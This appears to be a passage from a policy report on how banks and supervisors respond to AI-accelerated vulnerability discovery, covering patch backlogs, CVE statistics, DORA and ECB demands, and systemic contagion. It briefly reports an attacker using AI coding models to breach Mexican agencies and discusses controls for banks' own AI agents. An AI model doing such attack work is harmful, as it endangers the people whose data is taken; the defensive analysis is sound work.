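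Banks also have fewer chances to take payment systems offline for fixes. When they processed most payments in daytime batches, engineers could do maintenance at night. Cards and instant payments now run day and night, so any stop leaves someone unable to pay. A bank can sometimes avoid the stop by running two copies of a system and patching one while the other carries on. This works well for web servers but is harder for a ledger, because both copies have to agree on every balance throughout.

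Patching quickly can cause new problems. Tal Kollender, who heads the security company Remedio, told American Banker that a bank that patches quickly without knowing the effects may break something else, undo the patch, and then wait for the supplier while still exposed. A faulty update can cause widespread damage even without an attack. In July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, some of them at banks.

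People disagree about whether small banks are better or worse off than large ones. Ryan Hildebrand of Bankwell, a small American bank, told American Banker that his bank competes by making decisions quickly, which is plausible for approvals because a small bank has fewer committees. But quick approval doesn't help much if nobody is free to do the work. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes a large group of "trailing-edge organizations" that depend on old software and have too few security staff, and Moody's considers smaller banks more exposed. Hildebrand also said that much of the danger lies with the outside companies that run core processing and digital banking, whose patches a small bank can't speed up.

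### How far organisations have fallen behind

The US telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of data breaches across many industries. In the 2026 edition, 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, making flaws the most common way in for the first time in the study's 19 years (Verizon, 2026). That share was up from 20% a year earlier, while the share that began with stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*.

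These incidents happened between November 2024 and October 2025, before the models that alarmed finance ministers existed. Even perfect patching could have blocked the way in for at most 31% of them, and some of those probably involved zero-days with no patch to install.

CISA, the US cyber agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are already using. Organisations fully fixed 26% of these in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026).

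Part of the data came from Qualys, a company that sells tools for managing flaws. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), written for Qualys, reports that 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27%. Qualys counts every copy of a flaw separately, so the 65% closed within four weeks doesn't contradict Verizon's 26%. A company that patches 99 of its 100 servers has closed 99% of the copies but hasn't fully fixed the flaw, and an attacker may need only the unpatched server.

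Verizon suggested that the data may show a "speed of light" for remediation, a limit set by human judgement, maintenance windows and approvals, however hard people work. Abbasi concludes that no extra staff or tools can close the gap and that companies need automated repair, which Qualys sells. But the same data also suggest that organisations can handle more repairs than before, and that the supply of flaws grew faster. The number of cases rose from 295.8 million to 527.3 million in a year. If 73% of the first total and 65% of the second were closed within 28 days, the number closed in that time rose from about 216 million to 343 million, or by nearly 60%. Some of that increase may come from Qualys having more customers or scanning more machines.

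There is little evidence on banks alone. Moody's puts their median patching time at 69 days, which is shorter than its average across industries. This figure isn't comparable with Verizon's 43 days, which covers only flaws that attackers were already using and that organisations therefore had the most reason to fix.

### What a steady 1.4% means

The number of published flaws has grown even faster since then. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November. CVE.ICU, a separate public tally, had 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers says most of the flaws now appearing were found using AI. Many companies and researchers are finding them, since VulnCheck credits only 442 of them to Anthropic.

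VulnCheck also reports that attackers exploit a steady share of about 1.4%. This sounds reassuring, but a constant share of a doubled total is a doubled number:

- 1.4% of 48,150 is about 670 exploited flaws.
- 1.4% of 100,222 is about 1,400.

AI-found flaws seem as dangerous as other flaws. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, although 14 cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

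There are reasons to doubt the exact doubling. VulnCheck's own earlier count for 2025 was 422 exploited flaws out of more than 40,000, or about 1% (CyberScoop, *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*). Google counts more narrowly and found a smaller increase. It recorded 141 flaws that were both published and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The number of published flaws has grown partly because more organisations may now register them, so Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones.

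However, each count shows that attackers are using more flaws than a year ago. Banks don't know in advance which 1.4% of flaws attackers will use, so their staff have to assess about 70 for every one that is attacked.

### An invented bank's backlog

As a hypothetical example, suppose a bank learns of 300 flaws each week and its staff fix 250. The backlog grows by 50 a week, or 2,600 a year. Suppose also that one flaw in five is exposed, meaning it is on a system an outsider can reach.

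| What changes | Arrive per week | Fixed per week | Backlog after a year | Exposed flaws in it, fixed in random order | Exposed flaws in it, fixed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300 | 250 | 2,600 | 520 | 0 |
| Staff fix a fifth more | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrivals double | 600 | 250 | 18,200 | 3,640 | 0 |
| Arrivals double and staff fix 60% more | 600 | 400 | 10,400 | 2,080 | 0 |

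When the number of new flaws doubles but a bank fixes no more than before, its backlog grows seven times as fast. If attackers use 1.4% of flaws, as VulnCheck found, and the bank fixes flaws in random order, the number in the backlog that attackers will use rises from about 36 to about 255. A bank that was slightly behind in 2025 could be far behind by the end of 2026, even if it fixes flaws as fast as before.

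Fixing flaws faster works well while new flaws only slightly outnumber repairs. Before the doubling in new flaws, the bank needs to make 20% more repairs to stop its backlog growing. Afterwards, it would need to make 140% more.

Ranking flaws by exposure is the least expensive option. Even after the doubling, only 120 exposed flaws arrive each week, so a bank that makes 250 repairs a week can fix them all. The total backlog still reaches 18,200, and a bank that reported only this total would appear to be failing even though it had fixed the most dangerous flaws. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends a similar approach, ranking flaws by exploitation, exposure and the importance of the system to the business.

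The zeros in the last column are unrealistic, because staff will misjudge some flaws and an exposed flaw is still dangerous during the days it takes to fix. The internal flaws also matter once an intruder gets in another way, such as with a stolen password, and starts moving from machine to machine.

Evidence of exploitation, one of Abdullahi's criteria, can also come too late. In November 2026, attackers began using five flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records program, within 24 hours of the flaws' publication. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, found that none of them was in CISA's catalogue almost a month later. A bank that relied on the catalogue to decide what was urgent would not have prioritised them. FS-ISAC advises firms to give more weight to internet-facing systems, whether or not anyone has attacked them yet.

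### Finding more flaws or closing them faster

Many defensive uses of AI add to the first column of the table. Scanning code with a frontier model, hiring penetration testers and running scans more often increase the number of flaws a bank knows about, while automated tests, pre-approved routine changes and more engineers increase the number it fixes. Firms told the FCA that discovery was speeding up faster than their ability to respond, and that real flaws could overload repair teams even after experts had discarded many false findings.

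In *Security Stagflation*, the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit organisation, describes reports of flaws multiplying while the capacity to fix them barely changes. It compares this to stagflation, in which prices rise while output stagnates.

A bank that buys a better scanner but changes nothing else may gain little. Knowing about a flaw at least lets the bank shield the system, but experts who spend their week confirming minor findings have less time to fix major ones. A long list of open flaws is also valuable to a thief. The April version of FS-ISAC's *Sector Risk Advisory* warned that backlogs could become "a roadmap for targeted attacks".

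Sumeet Chabria, a consultant, told American Banker that banks need engineers who can automate repairs rather than more security analysts. This fits the example, where repairs are the bottleneck. FS-ISAC wants firms to automate tests, approvals and deployment where they can, and to judge the managers who own a system on how quickly they patch it as well as how well it runs. It also wants firms to replace software that suppliers no longer support. Removing a program that nobody needs is better still, because the bank won't have to fix its future flaws.

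Automated patching is easiest to trust where a failed patch does little harm and staff can reverse it quickly, so an internal website is a sensible place to begin. Chabria's goal of going from days to minutes would be most valuable for the core ledger, but an unchecked change there could also do the most damage.

### Protection before the patch

While a bank waits for a patch or tests one, it can make the flaw harder for attackers to reach. The main methods make different trade-offs between protection and disruption.

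Filtering is the least disruptive option. A web application firewall inspects each request before it reaches the system and blocks those that look like the attack. Customers notice nothing if the rule is good. But whoever writes the rule has to know what the attack looks like, and an attacker may be able to rewrite the request to get past it.

A bank can also isolate the system so that only a few named machines can connect to it. An intruder who takes it over anyway can then reach fewer other systems. But the bank first has to know which connections the system needs. Incomplete inventories make this difficult too, because blocking a forgotten connection can stop a payment service, just as a bad patch can.

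Removing access gives the strongest protection. Staff switch off the vulnerable feature, close remote logins or take the whole service off the internet, and customers or employees lose the function until the patch is in place. That may be a minor nuisance if only a few brokers use the tool, but removing access to mobile banking causes an outage for its customers.

Isolation and reduced access can help against a zero-day if they are in place beforehand, but filters for a specific attack can't. For example, a bank that had kept its cPanel login page off the public internet would have been much harder to attack during the 64 days before the warning.

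Shields also tend to stay in place after the emergency has passed. Once a filter is working, the patch seems less urgent, and the temporary exception may last for years. FS-ISAC tells firms to end long-standing exceptions wherever a patch exists and not to assume that the shield is enough. For an old core system that no longer gets patches, a shield may be the only protection until the bank replaces it.

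### More planned downtime

Some of the delay comes from availability targets. A service with a target of 99.9% can be offline for just under nine hours a year. Taking it offline for half an hour each week to install patches would add up to 26 hours. A manager held to that target has a good reason to save patches up and install them together, which leaves flaws open for longer.

The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a global association of financial firms, wants authorities and the public to accept more planned downtime. According to Crisanto and colleagues' summary, the IIF argues that frontier AI has shifted the balance towards patching quickly, even outside the usual maintenance windows, and that planned downtime should be treated as evidence of responsible security rather than as an operational failure. A bank can announce planned downtime, schedule it for a quiet hour and have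 engineers ready, none of which is possible when an attacker causes the outage.

European banks have asked for something similar. In *Frontier AI* (2026), a position paper, the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME) asks the ECB to let banks accept more service downtime so that they can patch. AFME wants supervisors to tell banks about this change privately, because a public announcement might weaken confidence in the financial system. This is hard to reconcile with the IIF's argument, because customers would notice the interruptions anyway and would be unlikely to see them as a sign of good practice if nobody had explained the policy.

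Both associations represent the firms that would benefit from looser targets. Banks could use the extra allowance to put off building systems that they can patch without taking them offline. More frequent patching has drawbacks even when it is permitted. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, mentions limits on testing, possible outages and staff fatigue from constant change, according to Financial Institutions News' *UK Finance blogs on Frontier AI*.

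There is still a strong case for allowing more downtime on old systems that a bank can't run in duplicate, especially now that supervisors are asking for faster patching. To fix flaws sooner on such a system, the bank needs either a higher limit on interruptions or patches that take less time to install. If a service can run as two copies, the bank should have to justify any interruption to customers.

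## What do supervisors ask of banks, and where does it fall short?

Supervisors mostly ask banks to follow existing rules, but faster. Since April 2026 they have pressed banks to find flaws sooner, patch more often and prepare to recover from successful attacks. Few have said how fast banks need to be. The figures they publish are also a better guide to weaknesses in banks' defences than to how many break-ins supervision prevents.

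### Familiar demands at a faster pace

Crisanto and colleagues compared eleven jurisdictions, from South Africa to Japan, whose authorities want much the same things from banks: boards that can decide quickly, faster patching and better recovery plans. Japan's finance minister and the president of BaFin both urged banks to patch faster. The Bank of Spain also asked for stricter quality control of new software, which would leave fewer flaws to patch later.

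The authorities generally saw no need for separate cyber rules for AI. Crisanto and colleagues describe a case that supports this view. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one attacker used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies and take data on up to 195 million people. AI did much of the technical work, but ordinary measures such as patching, changing passwords and dividing up the network could have closed many of the security holes.

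Existing rules fit less well when the bank itself runs AI agents, since a rule written for staff accounts may not suit a program that can look up data and change systems on its own. Crisanto and colleagues call for additional rules under which banks would keep a list of their agents, log what each one does, limit the data and tools it can reach, and have a person approve any high-impact action. Banks would also need a reliable way to stop an agent.

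How much pressure a bank feels from all this depends on the law behind it. The EU's is among the most detailed.

### What DORA requires of a bank

Under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience, a bank's board has final responsibility for technology risk and can't pass it on to the IT department. The bank must keep an inventory of its systems and the connections between them, and assess the risks of its old systems at least once a year. It must also test the systems behind its critical services every year and regularly check that it can restore data from backups. The law also covers incident reports and contracts with suppliers.

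The detailed rules that accompany DORA require banks to scan the systems that support critical or important functions for vulnerabilities at least once a week. Banks must also have an emergency procedure for urgent patches, deadlines for installing patches, and a process for when staff miss a deadline.

However, each bank chooses its own deadlines. One bank might allow three days for an urgent patch and another three weeks, and both would meet the requirement to set a deadline. A supervisor could still object that three weeks is too risky, but would have to make that case to each bank separately.

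A binding rule doesn't guarantee good practice either. DORA applied to the Luxembourg firms that scanned too rarely and patched late. Having an inspector check those firms' scan records would probably do more than a stricter rule.

In July 2026, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities (the ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and markets, responded to frontier AI with the *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026). It sets out steps that firms "may implement" under existing law and adds no new duties.

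### The ECB's letter of 7 July

The ECB went further. On 7 July Claudia Buch, who chairs its Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of all the banks it directly supervises. These are the largest in the euro area, and the ECB's (2026) stress test on geopolitical risk covered 110 of them. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) told each bank to send its ECB supervisors an action plan by 31 October. The plan had to set out concrete measures, the people responsible, the resources and a timetable.

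The demand also covered the European units of the American banks JPMorganChase, Goldman, Citi and Morgan Stanley, according to *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026).

Buch wanted banks to start with systems outsiders can reach, including third-party software and open-source components, and to patch faster and in larger volumes. Buch also asked them to improve their monitoring, check that their suppliers could keep up, and review whether they had enough staff and money for the work. Over the longer term, banks were asked to replace outdated technology, divide their networks into sections and rehearse recovery. The rehearsals should include very fast attacks, zero-days that affect many systems, and the loss of a cloud service.

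Most of this is advice. Buch offers the specific actions "for consideration", and only the plan has a firm date. The letter sets no maximum time for patching. It also doesn't give banks the extra downtime that AFME had asked for, although Buch wants banks' procedures for changing systems to allow quick repairs without making services unstable.

Two of the letter's demands are easier to enforce than the rest. Buch told banks to deal "without delay" with the weaknesses that earlier inspections and tests had found. Each is a known problem at a particular bank, so a supervisor can easily check whether it is still there. Buch also told banks to review the limits they set on their own risk, including measures of how often they patch. Once a bank puts a number in its plan, the ECB can hold the bank to it.

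Lawyers differ in emphasis. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) presents the letter as a use of DORA, while A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) calls it "a material escalation of supervisory expectations". Both descriptions are fair, because the law has not changed but a chief executive must now give the supervisor a dated plan. If a bank does too little, the ECB can order changes or raise the bank's capital requirement.

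Little has been published about what followed. According to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for euro-area finance ministers, the ECB was still assessing the plans on 9 November and intended to share good practices with banks. Comparing banks' practices could be valuable, because a bank that takes ten days to patch its login page cannot easily find out whether its competitors take three. PwC's *The EBA publishes follow-up Report on ICT risk assessment* (2026) notes that supervisors across the EU increasingly compare banks in this way.

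Banks had nearly four months to write their plans. The South Korean breaches and the PHP2Shell attacks both happened before the deadline. Buch had also asked for immediate measures, but nobody outside the ECB can yet tell how many banks took them.

### Attacks that supervisors order

Threat-led penetration tests go beyond a bank's written plans by showing what happens when skilled people attack it. Under DORA, authorities choose which banks must take these tests, mainly large and important ones. Each chosen bank must take one at least every three years unless its authority sets a different interval.

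Only a small group inside the bank knows about the test. Specialists first study which criminals or foreign states might attack the bank and how they work, then write attack scenarios based on their findings. Testers then spend at least twelve weeks attacking the bank's live systems, trying to reach targets such as the payment system. The bank's defenders believe that any intrusion they notice is real. Afterwards, the testers and defenders review the attack together, and the bank writes a plan to fix the weaknesses found. The authority confirms only that the test met the requirements, not that the bank passed.

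The tests check whether anyone notices the intruder and stops the attack in time, which scans and questionnaires can't do. Because the bank's defenders are at work during a live test, it is also a better guide than a simulated network to how the bank would cope with an attacker using a frontier model.

Three years is a long gap, though. Crisanto and colleagues cite an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the length of the cyber tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every 4.7 months. If that rate held for three years, the tasks would become about 200 times as long. A bank that did well in early 2026 would know little about how it would fare against the tools of early 2029.

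Tests can also be slower than real attacks, because human testers often move slowly to avoid detection. In criminal attacks in 2025, intruders took 29 minutes on average to get from the first machine to another, according to CrowdStrike figures that Crisanto and colleagues quote. An attacker with AI agents may also attack many banks at once, as the one in South Korea did. A test of a single bank can't show whether outside security firms could help ten banks in the same week. Authorities could shorten the interval between tests and have testers use AI agents, but each test ties up scarce specialists and carries some risk for live services.

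Stress tests cover part of the gap, because supervisors can run them at many banks at once. In 2024 the ECB gave 109 banks a fictitious scenario in which every preventive measure had failed. The ECB (2024) tested 28 of them more extensively and concluded that the banks had plans for response and recovery but could improve them. This kind of scenario is useful for testing recovery, but it doesn't show whether a bank could have kept the attacker out.

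### Britain, New York and the other letters

Outside the euro area, authorities also wrote to banks, mostly with less follow-up. The table compares the main texts.

| Text, all 2026 | Main demands | Legal force | How authorities check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB letter, July | Action plan; exposed systems first; faster patching | Expectation, based on DORA | Supervisors review each plan and monitor progress |
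| UK joint statement, May | Governance, flaws, suppliers, access, recovery | Expectation, based on existing rules | Normal supervision |
| CMORG guidance, June | Existing controls at much higher speed | None | No official check |
| New York guidance, May | Fewer ways in, better detection, readiness to recover | Guidance alongside a binding state regulation | Firms certify compliance with the regulation every year; inspections |
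| Hong Kong circular, June | Review of defences against attacks at machine speed | Expectation | Normal supervision; new testing framework in preparation |
| Australian letters, April and May | Faster patching, fewer exposed systems, tests of key controls | Expectation, based on existing rules | Normal supervision |
| Canadian bulletins | Up-to-date information for boards; stronger resilience | Guidance | Normal supervision |

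The Bank of England, the FCA and the UK Treasury issued the British statement together on 15 May. British rules on operational resilience give it more weight than its wording suggests. Each bank must decide how long an important service, such as payments, could be down before causing intolerable harm, and be able to restore it within that time even in a severe disruption. The rules set no deadline for patching, but a bank that patches too slowly may find it harder to stay within its own limit.

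The FCA's September review of frontier AI gives supervisors a better idea of how firms are coping, but it is much less useful for ranking banks or deciding which have fallen behind.

Voluntary guidance from the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) gives British banks a clearer timescale for repairs, of days or even hours. The group's members include banks, insurers and payment firms, and a Bank of England official co-chairs it. That makes it easier to write frank advice that engineers can use. But the banks that are slowest to make repairs may well be those that heed voluntary advice least.

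New York takes almost the opposite approach. Its Department of Financial Services has had a binding cybersecurity regulation since 2017. Firms must run yearly penetration tests and fix flaws promptly according to risk, and a senior executive must sign the annual statement of compliance. The department's May 2026 guidance describes what firms should consider when the threat becomes unusually high, and gives the release of frontier models as an example. Having to sign makes an executive pay attention, but it can also encourage a bank to document its compliance instead of looking for gaps.

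The Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to assume attackers could work at the scale and speed of machines, and to prepare for more attacks to succeed. Australia's banking supervisor, APRA, warned that AI would make attacks more likely, faster and larger. It later added that a foreign government's decision could cut a bank off from an AI supplier it relies on. In August APRA and the markets regulator, ASIC, published a checklist for boards and executives. Canada's supervisor, OSFI, focused on directors, who need to know how faster attacks would affect their bank's ability to prevent, detect and recover from them.

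These differences matter less for a large international bank, which has to satisfy several authorities and may adopt the strictest version everywhere. A bank that operates in only one country has less reason to go beyond what its own supervisor checks.

### The lighter American approach

US authorities called the heads of the big banks to Washington in April, but at the end of May *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reported that American regulators had still set no formal expectations on AI-enabled cyberattacks. Federal rules already required banks to protect customer information and manage their technology risks.

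Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress in June that frontier models had dramatically accelerated the discovery of flaws in critical infrastructure, including banks. Her response was to talk regularly with banks of all sizes, coordinate across government and review the regulators' approach in light of what banks said. She thinks banks should be free to adopt AI in ways that fit their business and how they are run.

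There is a good argument for this kind of tailoring. A bank with 60 employees and one outside supplier for nearly all its technology doesn't need the same programme as Citigroup, and a detailed rule from spring 2026 might already be out of date. The drawback is that neither banks nor examiners can easily tell when a bank has done enough.

Regulators also paused some cyber examinations in May. A pause can free security staff to fix flaws when many new ones are appearing, but it removes an outside check when undiscovered weaknesses are most dangerous. By the autumn, regulators were questioning banks about the threat.

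The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also released a framework for its examiners in the autumn. It mainly covers banks' own use of AI, for example to approve loans or detect fraud, and has limited bearing on attacks from outside. Cybersecurity is one of its sixteen parts. Examiners can look at whether a bank's controls prevent an AI agent from taking unauthorised actions, and whether the bank could contain a failure and keep its services running. The considerations it lists for examiners are illustrative, and the OCC plans to update them regularly. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

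### Should supervisors set a deadline for patches?

Critics can point out that supervisors who ask for "accelerated" patching without saying how fast is fast enough have no standard by which to fail a bank. A slow bank may speed up and still patch far too slowly. Some want authorities to act sooner, even if they are less thorough. In December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for "quick and dirty" answers from authorities, and for action on poor patching by big technology companies.

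The usual objection to a fixed deadline is that it can push a bank to install a patch before testing it, and that it gives the bank as long to fix a flaw on the customer login page as one on an isolated test machine. The invented bank in the previous section shows how large the second problem could be. Even after the number of new flaws doubles, that bank can fix every exposed flaw if it leaves the others for later. If its supervisor required it to fix every flaw within 30 days, it could not comply, and working through the list in order of age might leave thousands of exposed flaws open at the end of the year.

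The objection is much weaker against a deadline for fixing a few dangerous flaws than against a deadline for fixing every flaw. CISA already sets such deadlines for US federal agencies. A bank supervisor could do the same for internet-facing systems, and let a bank meet the deadline by shielding the system or taking it offline when the patch isn't ready. The supervisor's list of dangerous flaws would still omit those that attackers had only just begun to use, as CISA's catalogue did with OpenEMR, but the supervisor could catch a bank that left a well-known flaw open for a month.

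Supervisors could also ask banks for a few comparable figures without setting limits on them. Good examples would be the time a bank takes to protect an exposed system after a warning and the share of its systems that no longer receive support. DORA already requires banks to set their own patch deadlines, so an EU supervisor could begin by asking how often banks miss them.

### The cost in staff time

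Every plan, questionnaire and inspection takes staff time, often from the same people who repair flaws. The ECB evidently accepts this. In the July letter, Buch postponed the annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to adjust inspections case by case. Buch was also willing to consider changing the schedule for earlier recommendations if they concerned less urgent areas and needed a lot of work from the bank's technology risk staff.

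An action plan is worth writing if it leads to enough extra repairs to make up for the time spent on it. As a rough calculation, suppose the invented bank moves a tenth of its repair staff to the plan for the 16 weeks between the letter and the deadline. It makes 25 fewer repairs a week, or 400 in total. If the plan gets the bank the money and approvals to raise its repairs by a fifth, it gains 50 a week and makes up the loss in 8 weeks. If the plan adds only 5 repairs a week, that takes 80 weeks. A plan is therefore useful mainly when it changes what the board pays for, and a long document that only describes existing policies is a poor use of engineers' time.

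International banks must also describe the same controls to several authorities in different formats. A shared set of questions would save time without weakening any rule.

These demands burden small banks most, because the same person may answer the supervisor and install the patches. Most authorities therefore scale their demands to a bank's size. ASIC, for instance, wants a business's measures to suit its size and complexity, but also wants the business to be able to show that they work. DORA has simpler rules for some small firms, and small banks don't usually have to take threat-led tests.

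Attackers, however, may not leave small banks alone. In the South Korean attacks, the savings bank Yegaram reported more affected customers than Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana combined. It therefore makes sense to adjust paperwork requirements to a bank's size more than security requirements. A small bank can manage with a short policy and no separate committee, but it needs a second check at login as much as a large one does.

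### When a rule keeps defensive tools out

Some security rules can make it harder for banks to defend themselves with AI. South Korea has the best-known example. In March 2013 attackers wiped tens of thousands of computers at the country's banks and broadcasters. The authorities then made financial firms separate their internal networks from the internet, physically so for the most important systems. An employee who handles customer accounts and also needs the web may have to use two computers.

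The idea is sound because malicious code that reaches an office computer through an email can't easily travel to the ledger if the two aren't connected. The ECB advises banks to divide their networks into sections for a similar reason, though it doesn't forbid internet connections.

But the strongest AI models run in their makers' data centres, and banks reach them over the internet. Staff on a sealed network can't use these models to look for flaws in the bank's code or go through a night's worth of alarms, while attackers face no such restriction. Sealed networks may also receive patches and security updates more slowly.

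The Financial Services Commission began relaxing the rules in stages in 2024, at first by exempting approved uses of generative AI and online software. After the autumn breaches, the authorities were considering relaxing them further.

The breaches can support either side. Separation did not stop the attacker from getting in through systems for brokers, contractors and employees. But the regulator saw no sign that the attacker had taken anything directly usable for unauthorised payments. Separation may have helped to protect the core systems, although investigators have published too little to show that it did. If it did help, opening the networks generally would replace a working protection with one that nobody has yet tested in these banks.

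A narrow exception would be safer. The bank could use one controlled connection to send program code and security logs to an approved model, keep customer data out of it, and record everything that passes through. That would still expose sensitive material, since an attacker could use the code and logs to find weaknesses. The bank could instead run an open-weight model inside the sealed network, which needs no outside connection, but such models are usually somewhat weaker.

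The ECB's guidance has a milder form of the same problem. It encourages banks to consider AI tools for finding flaws, but only after a thorough risk assessment and with human oversight. Those conditions are reasonable for an agent that can change live systems, but a six-month approval process for a tool that only reads code and lists flaws could reduce security more than it improves it.

### Does supervision prevent breaches?

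Supervisors are good at finding weaknesses. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest annual review found deficiencies at 92% of banks, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. The results came out in November, almost two years after banks had to start complying with DORA.

The figures don show whether supervision has succeeded or failed, because they count problems that supervisors found, not attacks that banks avoided. A stricter examiner finds more deficiencies in the same bank, and a deficiency can be anything from a missing document to an unprotected payment system. The banks' security might also have been worse without supervision.

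The poor scores may also have had little financial effect on banks. The ECB (2026) kept capital requirements broadly stable for 2027, though individual banks may have had to hold more. It did make operational resilience one of its priorities.

Comparisons with other industries weakly suggest that supervision helps. Moody's found that banks patch more quickly than the average across industries, and supervisors check banks more closely than they check most companies. But banks also have more money to spend on security and more to lose from a theft, so they might well patch faster even without inspections. The autumn breaches in South Korea hint that supervision may not help, since they happened despite strict rules.

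Comparing the number of breaches before and after a new rule can mislead. DORA requires banks to report serious incidents, so reported incidents may rise even if fewer attacks succeed. Criminals also change their targets from year to year. A fairer comparison would use similar banks that came under stricter supervision at different times and count only incidents that become public regardless of the reporting rules, such as long payment outages.

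Repeated penetration tests could provide better evidence sooner. If testers took longer to reach the payment system the second time, or defenders caught them earlier, the bank would be better protected against real attackers. The testers would have to use comparable methods, which is difficult when attackers' tools change so quickly. Banks and authorities also keep individual results secret because they describe how to break in. Authorities could publish averages across many banks, such as the typical time to detection, without helping anyone attack a particular one.

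## How does a flaw at one supplier threaten many banks, and can rules reach the supplier?

A supervisor can make a bank patch its own servers, but the bank can't patch its cloud provider's. When a supplier that many banks share fails, even banks that don't use it can be affected, because banks owe each other money. The EU and the UK have started to oversee some large suppliers directly, but so far not the companies that mainly develop AI models.

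### From a failed system to a failed payment

Suppose a supplier's software fails and Bank A can't send the €4 billion it owes Bank B that day, or any other payment. Bank B owes Bank C €3 billion and had planned to use A's money, but has only €1 billion in its own account. B can send at most that €1 billion, leaving C €2 billion short, although neither B nor C uses the failed software. Other banks keep paying A, which can't pass the money on, so it piles up there. Once banks notice, they may hold back their own payments until they know who can still pay.

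All three banks may still own more than they owe. In that case a central bank can lend B and C the missing money, as the Federal Reserve did for American banks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 disrupted payments in New York. Lending helps much less if an attacker has altered A's records, because then nobody knows what A owes.

The damage depends heavily on which institution stops operating. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) cites a finding by Eisenbach and colleagues (2022) that an attack on the five most active banks in the main US payment network would affect about a third of the network by value. A payment or settlement system is even harder to replace than these banks. Adrian and colleagues cite outages at the Bank of England's payment system in 2023 and the euro area's TARGET services in February 2025, which disrupted core markets although no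 attacker was involved.

Depositors may also react. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, a paper for the Spanish research foundation Funcas (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026), describes a crisis in five stages: someone finds an exploit, banks' operations fail, banks stop meeting their obligations to each other, depositors panic, and forced sales disturb the markets. Past events give an idea of the possible scale. A ransomware attack on the Chinese bank ICBC in November 2023 disrupted the settlement of more than $9 billion in assets backed by US government debt, and Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion of deposits in one day in March 2023.

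Each of these stages has happened, but never all in one sequence. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors fled because of its bond losses, not a hacker. The ICBC attack caused no run. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 crashed millions of computers without starting a banking crisis. Accidents and thefts seem to stop well short of the fifth stage, usually because staff find a workaround or the system comes back within hours. These cases offer less reassurance about an attacker who wants the disruption to last and can choose the worst day for it.

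### The European warning and its three scenarios

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. It rated systemic cyber risk "elevated" in March 2026 and "severe" in June, according to *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (ESRB, 2026), which announced a formal warning on 7 July. In the warning, which isn't binding, the ESRB asks authorities to consider the risk in their supervision and calls on the EU to build its own expertise.

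A longer report published with it, the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), argues that the financial system has stayed stable partly because attacks rarely succeed, seldom overlap and take substantial resources to coordinate. AI weakens all three protections. Even unconnected attackers could then cause more disruption at once than the system can absorb.

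The report illustrates this with three invented scenarios, to which the ESRB attaches no probabilities.

- **Thefts from small institutions.** Criminals use AI against small banks, other lenders and crypto firms. Most survive, but authorities have to step in and wind up or restructure one bank. Customers move their money to larger banks, rating agencies downgrade the small ones, and borrowing becomes more expensive for them.
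- **Espionage.** Foreign intelligence services take three months to get into most large EU banks and financial authorities, and stay there unnoticed. Payments continue as usual. The banks slowly lose business to foreign competitors who know their plans.
- **Sabotage.** A hostile state attacks payment, clearing and settlement systems simultaneously and spreads false information to frighten the public. It also leaks its AI model so that criminals can join in. The backup arrangements can't cope, and the damage to the EU's financial system is severe and lasting.

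The South Korean breaches most resemble the first scenario, except that deposits reportedly fell at the five largest lenders, whereas in the scenario they flow from small banks to large ones. The sabotage scenario requires several things to go wrong together, including intelligence services misjudging the target. That makes it a poor basis for estimating how likely a crisis is, though it is a good script for a crisis exercise.

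The report is more immediately useful on which dependencies authorities can't see. DORA makes banks keep a register of their technology suppliers, and authorities can combine the registers to find suppliers that many banks share. But the registers may omit the suppliers' own suppliers and the open-source components inside products, and some firms don't have to keep a register. Authorities might know that 50 banks rent from the same cloud company without knowing that 50 other banks, with 50 different suppliers, all depend on the same encryption library.

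### A simulated break-in at an AI vendor

Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, tried to quantify the spread from one supplier. The simulation has 60 invented AI vendors, which provide services such as fraud screening and credit scoring, and 220 invented banks: 13 global giants, 75 regional banks and 132 small ones. The average bank uses about 11 vendors. The median vendor serves 32 banks, and the largest serves 194. The simulation also includes 1,400 links that represent debts between banks.

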